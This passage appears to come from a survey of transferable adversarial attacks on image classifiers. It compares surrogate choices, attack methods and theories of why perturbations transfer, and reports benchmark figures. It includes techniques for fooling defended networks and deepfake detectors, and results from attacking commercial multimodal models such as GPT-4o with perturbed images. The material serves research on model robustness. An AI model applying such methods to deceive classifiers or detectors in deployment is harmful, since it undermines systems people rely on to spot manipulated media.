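The next table gives error rates from the benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16/255.

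| Attack | ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| RAP (flat regions) | 99.9% | 78.9% | 43.1% |
| MEF (flat regions) | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS (transformed pictures) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

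All but the first of these attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate barely predicts transfer. OPS, the most successful, computes gradients on randomly perturbed and transformed versions of the picture. It made even transformers, whose designs differ greatly from ResNet-50's, misclassify nearly 95% of pictures. A single step therefore transfers better only than a naive multi-step attack. Averaging does need more computation, since 20 neighbours at each of ten steps require 200 gradients instead of one.

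All these figures are for the large perturbation limit. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that even the most successful attack in their comparison rarely transferred at a limit of 4/255.

An averaging method can also work better against some victims than others. One attack in the benchmark smooths the gradient with a blur, which approximates averaging it over slightly shifted copies of the picture. Compared with momentum alone, this attack raised DiffPure's error rate from 13.3% to 32.3% but lowered Swin's from 28.1% to 19.0%.

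### Flat regions of the loss

RAP and MEF look for perturbations around which the surrogate's loss is high everywhere, instead of the single point where it is highest. For RAP, the aim is

$$\max_{x^*}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_n} L(x^* + n)$$

where $x^*$ is the perturbed picture and $n$ is a small extra change. At each step, the attack finds the extra change that lowers the loss most, and computes its gradient from there.

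Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 10 that falls by 4 per unit of distance, and a broad peak of height 7 that falls by 0.5. An attack that maximises this loss ends at the narrow peak. If the victim's loss has the same shape but is shifted by two units, that perturbation gives a loss of only 2 on the victim, while one at the broad peak would have given 6.

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues plotted such a case for real networks. A perturbation that fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, but not the victim sat on a sharp peak in ResNet-50's loss surface that was absent from the victim's. They chose this image because the attack on it failed at first and succeeded after they modified the surrogate, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common such peaks are.

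The benchmark results fit the idea too, but they can't isolate the effect of flatness. MEF also samples neighbouring pictures and reuses their gradients, so averaging may account for some of its success.

### What taking the sign loses

Most of these attacks keep only the sign of each slope. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, work out how far this turns the step away from the gradient $g$:

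$$\cos\theta = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{N}\,\|g\|_2}$$

The cosine is 1 if all the slopes are equally steep, and $1/\sqrt{N}$ if only one pixel value has a nonzero slope. For slopes that follow a bell curve, it is about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. In that case, the half of the pixel values with the flattest slopes produce only a fifth of the step's effect on a linear network, though they change by the same amount as the rest. Their signs are also the most likely to differ between two networks, since a small change can reverse a slope close to zero.

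When the limit applies to each pixel value separately, however, the sign step also makes the longest possible perturbation. A single step that kept the gradient's proportions without changing any pixel value by more than 16 would be much shorter. An attack with many small steps is less constrained, because it doesn't reach the limit until late.

Cheng, Song and colleagues replaced the gradient's sign with the gradient itself in ten-step attacks on ImageNet networks. In one version, each step had the same Euclidean length as a sign step. In the other, the steps were longer, so more pixel values reached the limit of 16. The success rates below are averages over 16 pairs of surrogate and victim.

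| Attack | Sign | Gradient, same length | Gradient, longer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ten-step | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| With momentum | 57% | 55% | 60% |

For the plain attack, keeping the proportions helped, and lengthening the steps added a gain of about the same size. The second gain supports the suspicion that plain iterative attacks transfer poorly partly because their perturbations are short. With momentum, neither change helped much. The researchers attribute this to clipping, since the accumulated gradients are so large that most pixel values hit the limit even without longer steps. The running total of gradients may also have already cancelled many of the unreliable slopes.

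### Simpler and smoother surrogates

Attackers can also choose a surrogate whose gradient has fewer peculiarities to filter out. Demontis and colleagues measure these peculiarities by training the same kind of surrogate on many different samples of data and comparing the losses $\ell$ at one perturbed picture $x$. The variability of the loss is its variance across the training sets $D$:

$$V(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\ell^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_D[\ell]\right)^2$$

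This $V$ is a single number, unrelated to the $V$ of variance tuning. If four surrogates of one kind give losses of 1, 9, 2 and 8, the mean is 5 and the variability is 12.5. If four of another kind give 4, 5, 5 and 6, the mean is again 5 but the variability is only 0.5. A perturbation that raises the loss on one surrogate of the second kind will probably raise it on the others too, and possibly on a victim that was trained on yet another sample.

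On the MNIST digits 8 and 9, attacks built on surrogates with low variability transferred better. Within each learning algorithm, the strongly regularised version was a better surrogate than the weakly regularised one, and the difference was statistically significant. The same was true for Android malware. The simple surrogates did almost as well with a fifth of the training data (1,180 digits).

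Demontis and colleagues' attacks increase the surrogate's loss until it stops rising. They tend to get stuck at a small local maximum close to the original digit when the surrogate is complex, but have to go further when it is simple, which makes the perturbation larger and easier to see. A single step of fixed length can't get stuck this way, so the surrogate's simplicity may matter less for FG and FGS.

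The variability of two surrogates can be compared only if the same learning algorithm produced both. With the loss used here, doubling all of a classifier's scores quadruples its variability without moving the decision boundary. An attacker therefore can't use this measure to choose between a ResNet and a transformer.

For ImageNet, the best evidence on smoothness comes from Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, who modified existing surrogates. They trained each surrogate for one more pass through the data to match the predicted probabilities of a second network, called the witness. With a ResNet-18 as its witness, a ResNet-50's average gradient length fell from 0.056 to 0.032 on clean pictures and from 0.453 to 0.171 on perturbed ones. A vision transformer changed in much the same way. Perturbations from the modified surrogates transferred better at 4/255 across a wide range of attacks.

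The extra training smoothed the surrogate, though it also made it agree more with another network, which could improve transfer even without smoothing. The new perturbations also contained more broad, low-frequency patterns. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues associate these with features that people recognise and that many networks learn.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) treats a surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's as separate factors, and proves a lower bound on the chance of transfer that rises with each. The bound also depends on how accurate the surrogate is and how often the attack fools the surrogate. Changing the surrogate can therefore improve one factor and worsen another, which matters most for adversarially trained surrogates.

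### Do robust surrogates guide better?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether more robust surrogates transfer better. In November 2025, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that a surrogate's robustness doesn't correlate with transfer. A month later, Awad and colleagues concluded that adversarially trained surrogates transfer better than ordinary ones.

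Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench, a public collection, by their resistance to direct attack and picked ten from across the range. They used each as a surrogate against all the other defended networks, with nine attacks. For each attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success was between −0.5 and 0.5. The test included no ordinary networks, so it only compares defended surrogates with each other. With only ten surrogates, a correlation would also need to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link.

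Across the studies, robust surrogates work better against robust victims. The gap was large in Awad and colleagues' tests, as described earlier. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ordinary surrogates raised defended victims' error rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 3.4 to 4.4 for defended surrogates.

The two studies disagree mainly about attacks on ordinary victims. Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates worked slightly better, reducing the victims' average accuracy to 27%, compared with 33% for ordinary surrogates. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ordinary surrogates worked far better, raising the error rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 5 to 8 for defended surrogates.

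| | Awad and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Robust surrogates | Four, trained on changes of up to 2/255 | Three for each data set, from RobustBench |
| Attack limit | 16/255 | 4/255 on ImageNet, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| Attacks | One, with many steps and momentum | Nine |
| Better surrogates for robust victims | Robust | Robust |
| Better surrogates for ordinary victims | Robust, slightly | Ordinary, by far |

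The attack limit probably explains much of the difference. Awad and colleagues' surrogates were only lightly robust. A direct attack at 5/255 cut the accuracy of their robust EfficientNet-B0 from 65% to 8%, so one at 16/255 could surely fool it on nearly every picture. But Djilani and colleagues found that AutoAttack at 4/255 fooled the strongest robust ImageNet networks on only about a quarter of pictures. Most perturbations computed on such a surrogate at that limit don't fool the surrogate itself, so they are unlikely to fool other networks.

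The strength of the adversarial training may matter too. A little may smooth the surrogate while leaving its gradients fairly similar to an ordinary network's, but stronger training could lose more in similarity than it gains in smoothness. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that Inception-v3 was almost eight times better aligned with Inception-v4 than with an adversarially trained network. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reported a high success rate at 16/255 with a robust Swin as the surrogate, which also suggests that robust surrogates do best when the limit is large. None of these studies varied the limit and the strength of training together, so the explanation is untested.

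In Fenaux and colleagues' study, the LGV attack keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, without the defence, before computing the perturbations. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised ordinary victims' error rate by 89.5 percentage points, while the other eight attacks each raised it by at most 27. The researchers suggest that LGV did better because the extra training makes the surrogate less robust again.

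### The pairing of surrogate and victim

Averages over many victims hide large differences between surrogate-victim pairs. In Awad and colleagues' tests, attacks built on an ordinary DenseNet-121 cut the accuracy of the larger DenseNet-201 to 8%, but that of the transformer ViT-Base only to 53%. Attacks built on a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, cut both victims to 34%, which made them more effective against ViT-Base but much less effective against DenseNet-201.

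Robust surrogates lost their advantage when the surrogate and target came from the same architecture family. The ordinary DenseNet-121 was a better surrogate than its robust version for attacking the ordinary DenseNet-201, and the same was true of ViT-Tiny for attacking ViT-Base. Robustness helped most when the surrogate and target came from different families. Wang, Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend attacking defended systems with a surrogate whose sensitive pixels form a compact set, because other systems with related defences tend to be sensitive to the same pixels.

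The most systematic comparison comes from a different task, telling real faces from manipulated ones. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors by combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training pictures. They tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors at a limit of 8/255, using two attacks, CW-EOT and a version of AutoAttack. CW-EOT averages its loss over randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the picture.

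Both attacks fooled their own surrogate on more than 99% of pictures, but on average AutoAttack's perturbations transferred in only 7% of cases and CW-EOT's in 20%. Averaging over altered copies seems to help here as well, although CW-EOT also pushes the picture further past the surrogate's boundary. The table shows how many percentage points a shared characteristic added to the success rate with the others held equal.

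| What surrogate and victim share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training pictures | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All but the smallest of these gains are large compared with AutoAttack's average of 7% or CW-EOT's of 20%. The best surrogate also depends on the attack. Matching the victim's design helps most with AutoAttack, while matching its pretraining and training pictures helps most with CW-EOT. Perhaps CW-EOT's averaging over altered copies removes weaknesses peculiar to one design and leaves those that come from the data, but Mamede and colleagues didn't measure the gradients. They also trained each detector only once, and the detectors have just two classes, so the exact figures may not carry over to ImageNet.

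Attacks that transfer poorly on average can still expose a serious weakness. Mamede and colleagues counted how often at least one surrogate produced a perturbation that fooled the victim, excluding surrogates with the victim's exact design or full training set. With both attacks available, at least one surrogate succeeded for 64% of the pictures. An attacker with a single attempt couldn't know which surrogate to use for each picture, but a developer who tests a detector against only one surrogate could easily overestimate its safety by a wide margin.

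## Why is it easier to leave a class than to reach a chosen one?

Most of the success rates so far are for untargeted attacks, which need only one of ImageNet's 999 wrong classes to outscore the correct class $y$. A targeted attack is much harder, because the chosen class $t$ has to outscore all 999 others:

$$\text{untargeted: } z_j > z_y \text{ for some } j \neq y \qquad\quad \text{targeted: } z_t > z_j \text{ for every } j \neq t$$

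Suppose the correct class scores 10, a third class 7 and the chosen class 2. Each unit of a step towards the chosen class raises that class's score by 0.06 and lowers the correct class's by 0.02. It also raises the third class's by 0.03, perhaps because the two wrong classes look alike. The third class overtakes the correct class after 60 units, which is enough for an untargeted attack. The chosen class overtakes the correct class after 100 units but doesn't overtake the third class until about 167.

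### One step rarely reaches the chosen class

For each of their 100 photographs, Liu and colleagues picked a wrong label unrelated in meaning to the correct one and took one FG step to raise its probability. At an RMSD of about 23.5, the surrogate predicted the chosen label for only one picture, and each of the other networks did so for at most two. Untargeted steps of the same size nearly always made the surrogate misclassify the picture. Longer steps didn't help, and for most pictures no step length produced the chosen label.

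Liu and colleagues point to how few different labels each network predicts on the plane through VGG-16's gradient. ResNet-50 predicts 9, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 predict 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet predict 21 each. For each network, about 98% or 99% of ImageNet's labels therefore appear nowhere on the plane, and a one-step attack searches only a single line.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the plane follows the gradient for leaving "anemone fish", while a targeted step follows the gradient for the chosen class. If the scores were linear and the classes' gradients unrelated, the chosen class's score would rise faster than any other along a targeted step and would eventually become the highest. This doesn't happen at any step length, which suggests that the surrogate's scores stop changing as the original gradient predicts too soon, though clipping may also interfere with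 very long steps. The first-order estimate has to hold much further for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one, which only has to cross the nearest boundary.

An attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes can adjust to the curvature of the scores. Liu and colleagues' optimiser made the surrogate predict the chosen label for every picture at an RMSD of about 23, but another network predicted that label in at most 4% of cases. Raising the RMSD to about 31 made almost no difference.

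A targeted perturbation can push the victim out of the correct class without reaching the chosen one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a competing team's test on 1,000 pictures. Targeted attacks computed on a single network made other networks less accurate but almost never made them give the chosen label.

### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues got chosen labels to transfer by attacking four networks together and testing the fifth. The optimiser looks for a picture $x^*$ with a low value of

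$$-\log\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_t^{(i)}(x^*)\right)$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the chosen class. The table shows averages for victims that weren't among the surrogates.

| Attack | Untargeted: any wrong label | RMSD | Targeted: chosen label | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One FG step, one surrogate | 82% | 23.5 | 0.7% | 23.7 |
| Optimiser, one surrogate | 80% | 22.9 | 1.6% | 23.2 |
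| One FG step, four surrogates | 79% | 17.2 | 0.6% | 30.8 |
| Optimiser, four surrogates | 97% | 17.4 | 32% | 30.5 |

The jump from 1.6% to 32% probably occurs because the optimiser has to find patterns that work on several networks, and such patterns are more likely to work on a fifth. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one surrogate doesn't fool the other three. The larger perturbations don't explain the jump, since the optimiser with one surrogate reached only 1.5% at an RMSD of about 31. The victim's design still matters. The chosen label transferred for 38% to 46% of pictures when the victim was a ResNet and the surrogates included the other two ResNets, but for only 24% when the victim was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet.

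The surrogates themselves gave the chosen label for between 63% and 99% of the pictures. The formula allows a surrogate to miss the label because it only averages the surrogates' probabilities. If three surrogates give the chosen class a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0, the loss still falls to about 0.3.

Liu and colleagues also drew a plane along one of these targeted directions, computed without ResNet-101. The four surrogates' regions for the chosen label largely coincided. ResNet-101's region had nearly the same centre but was much smaller. This result comes from only one photograph, but it fits the success rates, because ResNet-101 has the chosen class nearby but the attacker has to hit a small area to reach it.

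Using several surrogates also worked better against Clarifai's labelling service, which returned tags close to the chosen label for 18% of the pictures made with four surrogates and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. For a picture of a pug altered to be labelled "sea lion", the service returned the tags "sea seal" and "ocean".

In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) counted the gains and losses from adding a second surrogate. They ran a ten-step targeted attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, then repeated it with DenseNet-121 as an additional surrogate.

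| Outcome | ResNet-18 alone | With DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| Only ResNet-18 fooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| Both fooled, different wrong labels | 250 | 216 |
| Both fooled, same wrong label | 426 | 842 |

The second surrogate nearly doubled the number of shared mistakes, although the attack fooled ResNet-18 far less often. Most of the perturbations it removed had worked only on ResNet-18.

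### Why a single step on several surrogates gains less

Liu and colleagues suggest that a combined gradient works less well because the surrogates' gradients are nearly perpendicular, which leaves the combination almost perpendicular to each of them. Simple geometry makes this more precise. Suppose $k$ surrogates and the victim have gradients of equal length, and every pair has the same alignment $c$. The average of the surrogates' gradients then has these cosines:

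$$\text{with each surrogate: } \sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}} \qquad\quad \text{with the victim: } \frac{c\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)c}}$$

| Surrogates | Cosine with each surrogate ($c = 0.02$) | Cosine with the victim ($c = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.087 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.106 |

With four surrogates, the combined gradient is about 59 degrees from each surrogate's own. Compared with a step along one surrogate's gradient, a step along the combined gradient has to be about twice as long to fool that surrogate, but only about half as long to fool the victim. However many surrogates the attacker adds, the cosine between the step and the victim's gradient stays below 0.14, its value for a step along the shared part alone.

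In the untargeted tests, one FG step on four surrogates fooled the victim almost as often at an RMSD of 17 as a step on one surrogate did at 23.5, so combining the gradients helps somewhat. The four-surrogate step also left more of the surrogates' own predictions correct. The optimiser gained much more from using four surrogates because it could recompute their gradients as the image changed. In a targeted attack, a better starting direction makes little difference if the line in that direction doesn't pass through the chosen class.

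Perpendicular gradients can become a problem for multi-step attacks too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a separate group from the one behind the 2016 experiments, attacked up to 64 surrogates at once. In an ordinary momentum attack, the surrogates' gradients increasingly cancelled as the group grew, and progress stalled. The researchers therefore used an attack that favours directions on which the surrogates agree. Its targeted success rate rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of surrogates $T$:

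$$\text{success rate} \approx \alpha \log T + C$$

Under this rule, going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps only as much as going from one to two. The rule can't hold forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The untargeted attack came so close to 100% success that the researchers had to lower the perturbation limit to 2/255 to see any trend. They used a limit of 8/255 for the targeted attack.

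### How often do fooled networks agree on the wrong label?

Even when an attack doesn't aim for a chosen label, different networks often make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues perturbed pictures with VGG-16, using the optimiser, FG and FGS. When two networks both misclassified a picture, they gave it the same wrong label 13% to 43% of the time. The average was about 34% for two ResNets and 18% for networks with different designs.

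Some of this agreement arises because the networks tend to give certain labels to heavily perturbed pictures. After the optimiser's attack, the networks predicted "jigsaw puzzle" for 7% to 15% of the pictures, and GoogLeNet predicted "prayer rug" for 12%. But if two networks picked their labels independently with these frequencies, these common labels would make them agree in only about 2% or 3% of cases. So the wrong class closest to a particular picture must also sometimes be the same for different networks.

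This agreement does little to help an attacker choose the label. An untargeted attack reaches a wrong class that the picture was already close to, and similar training probably gives different networks similar neighbouring classes for the same picture. Liu and colleagues chose distant labels for their targeted attacks, and the attacks almost never transferred from a single surrogate.

Waseda and colleagues studied agreement more systematically on three datasets of small images, each with ten classes. They considered only images that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate afterwards. If the victim gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, they called it a "same mistake", and if it gave another wrong label, a "different mistake". Most of the victim's errors were same mistakes, whereas only one in nine would be if the victim chose randomly among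 the nine wrong classes.

The two networks made the same mistake more often when their boundaries were closer together along the surrogate's gradient. The correlation between this distance and how often they made the same mistake was stronger than −0.9. The maps by Liu and colleagues and the measurements by Tramèr and colleagues showed that networks place the edge of the correct class in similar positions. Waseda and colleagues' result suggests that the borders between wrong classes are often similar too. They also report a correlation above 0.99 between how often the networks made the same mistake and the victim's total error rate, but this is less informative because those mistakes make up most of the total.

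Different mistakes never disappeared, however. On STL-10, a collection of 96-by-96-pixel photographs, one-step targeted attacks caused them in about 20% of cases even between two networks with the same design and starting parameters. They also occurred between a network and an earlier version of itself. Larger perturbations made same mistakes more common, but the share of different mistakes stayed about the same or grew. A longer step can therefore make the victim misclassify an image without making it choose the surrogate's wrong class.

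An attacker with access to two networks can make a single perturbation that sends each network to a different chosen class. Waseda and colleagues did this with randomly chosen classes and succeeded on more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 pictures. They conclude that one perturbation can contain patterns for several classes, and that networks differ in how much weight they give to each pattern.

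### Has the gap narrowed?

Targeted attacks have improved a great deal since 2016, partly because researchers stopped treating them as untargeted attacks with a different label. Li, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, found that the usual loss is poorly suited to the task. The slope of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the chosen class's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1$$

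which shrinks to almost nothing as the surrogate becomes confident in the chosen class. In an untargeted attack, the corresponding slope has size $1 - p_y$ and grows as the attack succeeds. A targeted attack can therefore stall once it has convinced the surrogate, although the perturbation may still be far from convincing any other network.

Li and colleagues replaced this loss with one whose slope doesn't fade, and added a term that pushes the picture away from its correct class. They tested the changes on two existing attacks, using five surrogates and changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. The average success rate on a sixth network rose from 29% to 38% for one attack and from 31% to 39% for the other.

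A simpler remedy is to maximise the chosen class's raw score and take many more steps. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for this attack with a single surrogate, across twelve pairings of four convolutional networks. The average success rate was about 8% after 20 steps, 20% after 100 and 22% after 300. It rose from 31% to 72% for the best pairing, but only from 0.3% to 1.3% for the worst. Some of the failures in earlier tests may have come from stopping too soon.

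The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues allows a direct comparison, because the researchers ran several attacks in both versions with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 16/255. These are averages for the three other convolutional networks and the four transformers:

| Attack | Convolutional, any wrong label | Convolutional, chosen label | Transformers, any wrong label | Transformers, chosen label |
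|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILPD (mixes middle-layer values) | 81.8% | 0.7% | 60.6% | 0.9% |
| STM (mixes in restyled copies) | 89.1% | 17.0% | 71.9% | 13.7% |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 94.4% | 22.7% | 77.1% | 30.1% |
| OPS (random changes and transformations) | 98.7% | 24.3% | 94.8% | 23.2% |
| L2T (learned transformations) | 93.3% | 82.8% | 79.6% | 73.7% |

On undefended networks, the best attack, L2T, now reaches a chosen label almost as often as it causes any error. L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step, and it made transformers predict the chosen label for 74% of the pictures. In 2016, attacks using a single surrogate did this for less than 2%, even though the networks were much more similar. But the targeted attacks took 300 steps and the untargeted ones only ten, so comparing their success rates favors the targeted attacks. This probably explains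 why L2T did better on one transformer, Visformer, with a chosen label (93.6%) than without one (88.0%). The other four attacks still reach a chosen label far less often than they cause any error.

Adding surrogates doesn't guarantee success either. With four convolutional networks as surrogates, the benchmark's basic attack made transformers err on 54% of pictures but produced the chosen label on fewer than 1%. MBA, a more elaborate method that samples many variants of the surrogate's parameters, produced the chosen label on 41%.

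Most defended systems are much harder to push into a chosen class. L2T's targeted success rate was below 3% on four of the five defences, though it was 87% on HGD. Its untargeted rates on those four were between 40% and 80%, but ordinary mistakes inflate them. Such mistakes almost never match the attacker's chosen label, so the targeted rates measure the attack's effect more cleanly. OPS is an exception, with targeted rates of 36% to 70% on the defences but only 13% to 34% on the undefended victims. No other attack shows this pattern, and it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

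All of the benchmark's results use a large limit, which may matter even more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper shows that perturbations look more like the chosen class as the number of surrogates grows. The researchers write that at limits of 16/255 and above, the task starts to resemble generating a picture of that class. They also attacked several commercial models, using twelve image encoders (networks that turn pictures into lists of features) as surrogates. GPT-4o mentioned the chosen object when describing an average of 86% of the pictures at 16/255 and 47% at 8/255. This test is easier than changing a classifier's label, because the description could also mention the original object. At 16/255, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with "cat" but only 52% with "car", which was the hardest of the five objects for all nine models tested.

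## Why do separately trained networks share weak directions?

Untrained networks don't share weak directions. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that perturbations computed for the same picture on two networks with random weights tend to be perpendicular. The theorem on random networks can therefore explain why each network has an error close to every picture, but not why two networks share some of these errors. The overlap must arise during training, and researchers disagree about how.

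### Similar linear weights

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. A learning algorithm that generalises has to find roughly the same weights from different samples of data, so a step against one network's weights also goes against another's. To cause an error, the step only needs to be long enough and to point partly along the attacked network's gradient.

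To test this, they perturbed MNIST digits using a deep network and gave them to two shallow classifiers, a linear classifier and an RBF network. The RBF network is much less linear because it is confident about a class only near a stored template. When the deep network and the linear classifier both erred, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network. Random choices among nine wrong labels would agree 11% of the time.

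The linear classifier's higher agreement supports the theory, but the RBF network's figure is surprisingly high. Goodfellow and colleagues take it as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear. The agreement may also arise because some digits look alike, so that a damaged 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0 for almost any classifier.

On MNIST, networks trained from different random starting points seem almost interchangeable. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve such networks. Perturbations designed to fool all twelve raised the error rate of the averaged prediction to 91.1%, and perturbations designed to fool only one raised it to 87.9%.

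Liu and colleagues' 2016 measurements on ImageNet are much harder to reconcile with the theory. The gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular, and the networks did not usually assign the same wrong label. If the networks resembled one linear classifier, their gradients would be nearly parallel and their wrong labels would usually match. A weaker version of the theory could still be true, because similar linear weights could account for the small part the gradients share.

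*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' theory by removing nonlinear steps from part of a surrogate. The more linear surrogates produced perturbations that transferred better. This fits the theory, but perturbations from smoother surrogates also tend to transfer better, so the result doesn't show that the attacked networks are close to linear.

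### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small change. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks use these patterns along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them fools both.

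They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this is still true after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)] \geq \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

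A fragile feature (the paper calls it "non-robust") is useful but not robust.

Suppose a classifier can use two independent measurements of a picture. The first averages +50 in one class and −50 in the other, with a standard deviation of 50 within each class. The second averages +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier gets 84% of pictures right using the first measurement alone, 98% using the second alone, and 99% using both.

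The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.02 and 2. A typical picture of the first class has a score of 0.02 × 50 + 2 × 2 = 5. The gradient has a length of about 2, so a step of 2.5 reaches the boundary. A classifier that used only the first measurement would need a step of 50, but it would misclassify 16% of pictures. Fragile features could therefore explain why trained networks have such steep gradients compared with their margins.

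The best evidence comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, the pictures would look mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
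|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog has the label "horse" in training, a network that relies on what people see will call new dogs horses. But the new CIFAR-10 network labelled 43.7% of clean pictures correctly, so it must have learned mostly from the perturbations. The perturbations had a length of 0.5, or an RMSD of about 2.3.

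To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures perturbed with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these pictures were easier to fool with the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained on ordinary pictures instead. The theory predicts this result, though five designs is a small sample.

Goh (2019) questioned the relabelling experiment in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showing that the perturbations also contain faint traces of robust features, which account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that the version with fixed classes rules out this explanation, because the robust features in that version predict the wrong label.

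In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unperturbed pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the original test set. Wallace sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new network picks up the old one's features, but argue that it could do well on clean pictures only if those features were useful.

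Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they are useful in general. If they are, networks should be able to learn good representations of pictures from them alone.

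### Perturbations that don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network can also have weaknesses of its own. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with ten more that differed only in their random starting points. He then looked for perturbations that pushed the first network $f$ towards a chosen class $t$ while the other ten, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, kept predicting the correct class $y$. The attack minimises

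$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

He tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them.

| Attack and limit | Fools the first network | Chosen label transfers to a new network | Accuracy after training on relabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8/255 per pixel value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
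| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per pixel value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new attack worked almost as well on the first network, but its perturbations hardly ever transferred. A new network trained on the perturbed pictures also learned nothing useful about clean ones. With perturbations limited to 8/255, that network gave 75.9% of clean pictures the shifted label, as expected if it had learned from the visible content alone.

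Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's results fall on the same trend line as their five designs, since the perturbations that don't transfer are also the ones from which networks learn nothing. I think this is right, but the attack removes whatever eleven similar networks have in common, which could include effects of the ResNet-18 design as well as features of the data.

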